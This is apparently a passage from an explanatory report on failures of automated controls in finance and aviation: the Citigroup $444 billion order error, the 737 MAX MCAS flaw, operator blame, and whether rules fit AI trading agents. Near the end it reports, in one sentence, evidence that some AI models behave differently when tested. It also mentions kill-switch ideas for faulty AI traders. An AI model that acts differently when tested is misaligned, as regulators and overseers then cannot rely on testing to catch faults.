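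More systematic studies have produced conflicting results. Cho and colleagues (2003) examined share prices in Taiwan, where no share could move more than 7 percent in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. The different rules may explain the different results, because a trader has less reason to hurry if a limit leads to an auction within minutes than if it may prevent a sale until the next day.

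The American market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, and the market never went on to fall 13 percent, the next threshold. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. But on three of the four days, the market fell 7 percent within about five minutes of opening, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before the halt. A halt seems least likely to cause a rush if it is short and the next threshold is far away. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, whereas the American ones are at least six points apart.

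None of these studies tested AI traders. A program that predicts a halt better than people do could sell earlier, which might worsen the rush or spread it over a longer time.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

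Citigroup's systems did not simply let it through:

| Step | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | None | $444 billion |
| Two limits that the trader could not override block part of it | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects seven orders | About $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Other automatic controls suspend 242 orders | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

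At 8:56 the trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, says that 65 were firm blocks and the rest were warnings that a trader could override. The trader overrode all of those warnings. A final message gave the total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

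An execution algorithm then began to sell the shares in small pieces, matching its pace to the day's expected trading volume. It did this correctly, since it had no way to detect that the sale was unintended. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close.

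The algorithm's slow pace limited the damage. It was supposed to spread its selling over the rest of the day, so most of the remaining $26 billion was still unsold when the trader cancelled the sale.

The Citigroup staff who were supposed to watch for such mistakes missed this one. It was a bank holiday in Britain, and the usual monitoring team had handed its work to another desk, which did not react to 284 alerts. A separate team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts the team should have received. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

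A limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order. The FCA noted that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The London desk instead had a limit of $2 billion on each stock. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders could pass. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million, about a fifth of the average order.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. Both fines included a 30 percent discount for settling.

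### What reviews of controls can miss

The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were weak. In May 2018 a trading desk tried to buy and sell the same shares for a client simultaneously, but only part of the purchase went through in time. The error pushed up the price and cost Citigroup $2.7 million. Like Knight, Citigroup had a smaller loss as a warning before its larger one.

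Citigroup's own auditors examined the London desk's business a month later. They tested 19 controls, found four badly designed, and rated the controls 79 percent effective overall, which matches 15 out of 19. A score like this can be misleading, because one missing limit may matter more than all the controls that work. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time. Following an order through all of them might have exposed the gap.

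This makes a more recent result harder to interpret. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before sending them, and their self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018. But some had outdated policies, tested programs against too few market conditions, or employed compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to challenge it. Some firms that used another company's algorithms poorly understood how that company had developed them.

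The FCA relied mainly on the firms' documents, the data they supplied and meetings with them. These sources are good evidence that the firms know the rules and take them seriously, but weaker evidence that their limits would stop an order like Citigroup's. The best test would be to send deliberately faulty orders through a copy of each firm's whole system. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had required two firms to attest to their progress.

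Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that European regulators jointly reviewed firms' order checks in 2024 to follow up on the crash that Citigroup's error had set off in the Nordic markets. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which draws on that review, came out almost four years after the error.

### How a certified system brought down two aircraft

Aviation's stricter approval process has also failed. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

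MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor wrongly showed the angle as too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and when the pilots pulled it up, MCAS pushed it down again. The software did what its specification required, so more testing against that specification would not have prevented the crashes.

The failure began with the safety assessment. Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. American rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a higher rating would have made relying on one sensor very hard to justify.

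Invented figures illustrate how much depended on the pilots. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and a fleet of 350 aircraft flies a combined 3,500 hours a day. A sensor will then fail about every 29 days. If pilots recover from 99 of every 100 failures, there will be a crash about every eight years, but if they recover from only half, there will be one about every two months.

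Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development but did not give the FAA a complete account of the final design. The FAA had delegated much of the approval to Boeing's own employees and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly.

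After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots and allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilots.

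The MCAS case weakens the claim that aviation has solved these problems. It is also worrying for learned systems, because MCAS was simple enough for any competent engineer to understand and the FAA still approved it without seeing the danger. But the known remedies would have worked if Boeing and the FAA had applied them properly.

### Blame for the nearest person

Boeing's early public statements emphasised what the pilots could have done. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang had described this pattern in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of liability for autopilots and cruise control. They found that American law continued to treat the pilot as responsible as machines took over more of the flying. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a court held that the pilot of an army aircraft on autopilot still had to keep a proper lookout.

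Elish and Hwang therefore expected courts to find someone to hold liable when driverless cars failed, but feared it would be the wrong person, because the designers of an automated system shape what happens while the operator gets the blame. Elish later called such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

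Misplaced blame also makes the next failure more likely. If a company can blame its operator, it has less reason to improve the design, and the operator usually has no power to improve it.

The Uber crash in Tempe fits this argument closely. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although its engineers had disabled automatic emergency braking. The safety driver, who was looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

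Other cases fit less well. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company, who had allowed one controller to work alone at night. Boeing agreed in 2021 to a $2.5 billion settlement, most of it compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors also charged one of its senior pilots with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

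In the trading cases, regulators held the firms responsible for the mistakes of Knight's technician and Citigroup's trader. The rules make this easier by requiring firms to have working controls, so a regulator has to show only that the controls were inadequate, no matter who made the mistake that exposed them.

A firm remains responsible for its trading algorithms even when it outsources the work. Citigroup's German arm had handed the monitoring of its algorithms to London, but the German regulator still held it responsible and fined it €12,975,000, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). Under RTS 6, a firm is also fully responsible for trading software it buys from a supplier. The same principle could apply to an AI agent that a bank rents from a developer.

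### Who paid

| | Knight Capital | British flight planning | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore most of the known cost | The firm and its shareholders, more than $460 million | Airlines, about £65 million | The firm, $48 million before fines |
| Penalty | $12 million | None from the independent review | About £61.6 million in Britain and €13 million in Germany |
| Others who lost | Investors who traded at distorted prices | Passengers, who lost time and some money | Investors who sold during the fall |

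Knight's loss was itself a deterrent, and the penalty added less than 3 percent to it. Citigroup lost far less and could easily afford it, so the fines, which exceeded the loss, were the stronger deterrent. The fines did not compensate anyone, and a pension fund that sold €10 million of shares at prices 3 percent too low lost €300,000 that it probably had no practical way to recover.

The British case had the weakest link between causing the harm and paying for it. Airlines had to feed and accommodate stranded passengers or refund them, even though the fault was in a system they did not run. Ryanair complained that NATS did not have to reimburse the airlines. Passengers generally could not claim extra compensation, because the cause was outside the airlines' control. If NATS had to pay the full cost of every failure, it would have more reason to prevent them. But it recovers most of its costs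 through charges to airlines, so they might end up paying anyway.

The largest gap in accountability followed the flash crash. The fund behind the E-mini sale faced no penalty because the sale was legal, and the firms whose programs withdrew from the market had broken no rule either. Sarao was punished for spoofing, but nobody had to compensate investors for the crash as a whole. Rules about a firm's own controls work well when one firm makes a mistake, but they are much less effective when the harm comes from many firms that each obey the rules.

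### Do the rules need to change for AI agents?

British financial regulators have long preferred rules that apply the same way whatever technology a firm uses. On 30 June, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, Breeden (2026) asked whether such rules are still enough. She said they were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person involved in everything an agent does was probably unrealistic. Seers (2026) described this as a potential shift for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient. Three months before the speech, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

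Some existing rules should work as well for agents as for people. Examples are a limit on an order's total value, provided the agent can't change it, and the rule that a firm is responsible for its outsourced systems.

Other rules depend on conditions that agents may not meet. Approving each substantial update works if programs change in distinct steps, and testing works if a program behaves the same way in a test as in the market. Breeden, too, cited evidence that some models behave differently when tested. She also asked who should be liable when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment for a customer. If someone asks an agent to book a holiday and it books the wrong week, the fault could lie with the customer's instructions, the agent's developer, the bank or the travel company.

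Rules for individual firms also barely address agents that react alike. The Bank of England's joint simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, examine this problem. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), announced on 4 June, will have language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike.

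Breeden said the work could also explore remedies, including giving agents goals that take account of the public interest. Another possibility was a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The central banks have not announced a design for such a safeguard, and the project's stated aim is to understand how the models invest.

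Researchers could use the simulated market to test a market-wide trading halt by running the same crash with no halt, with a halt the agents know about, and with one they do not expect. If the agents sold earlier only when they knew the threshold, that would be direct evidence of a magnet effect among AI traders. The researchers could then vary the length of the halt and the distance to the next threshold, and add firms that need to trade during the halt to protect themselves against losses. These tests would show whether a halt can contain a collapse without trapping firms in positions they can't afford to hold.
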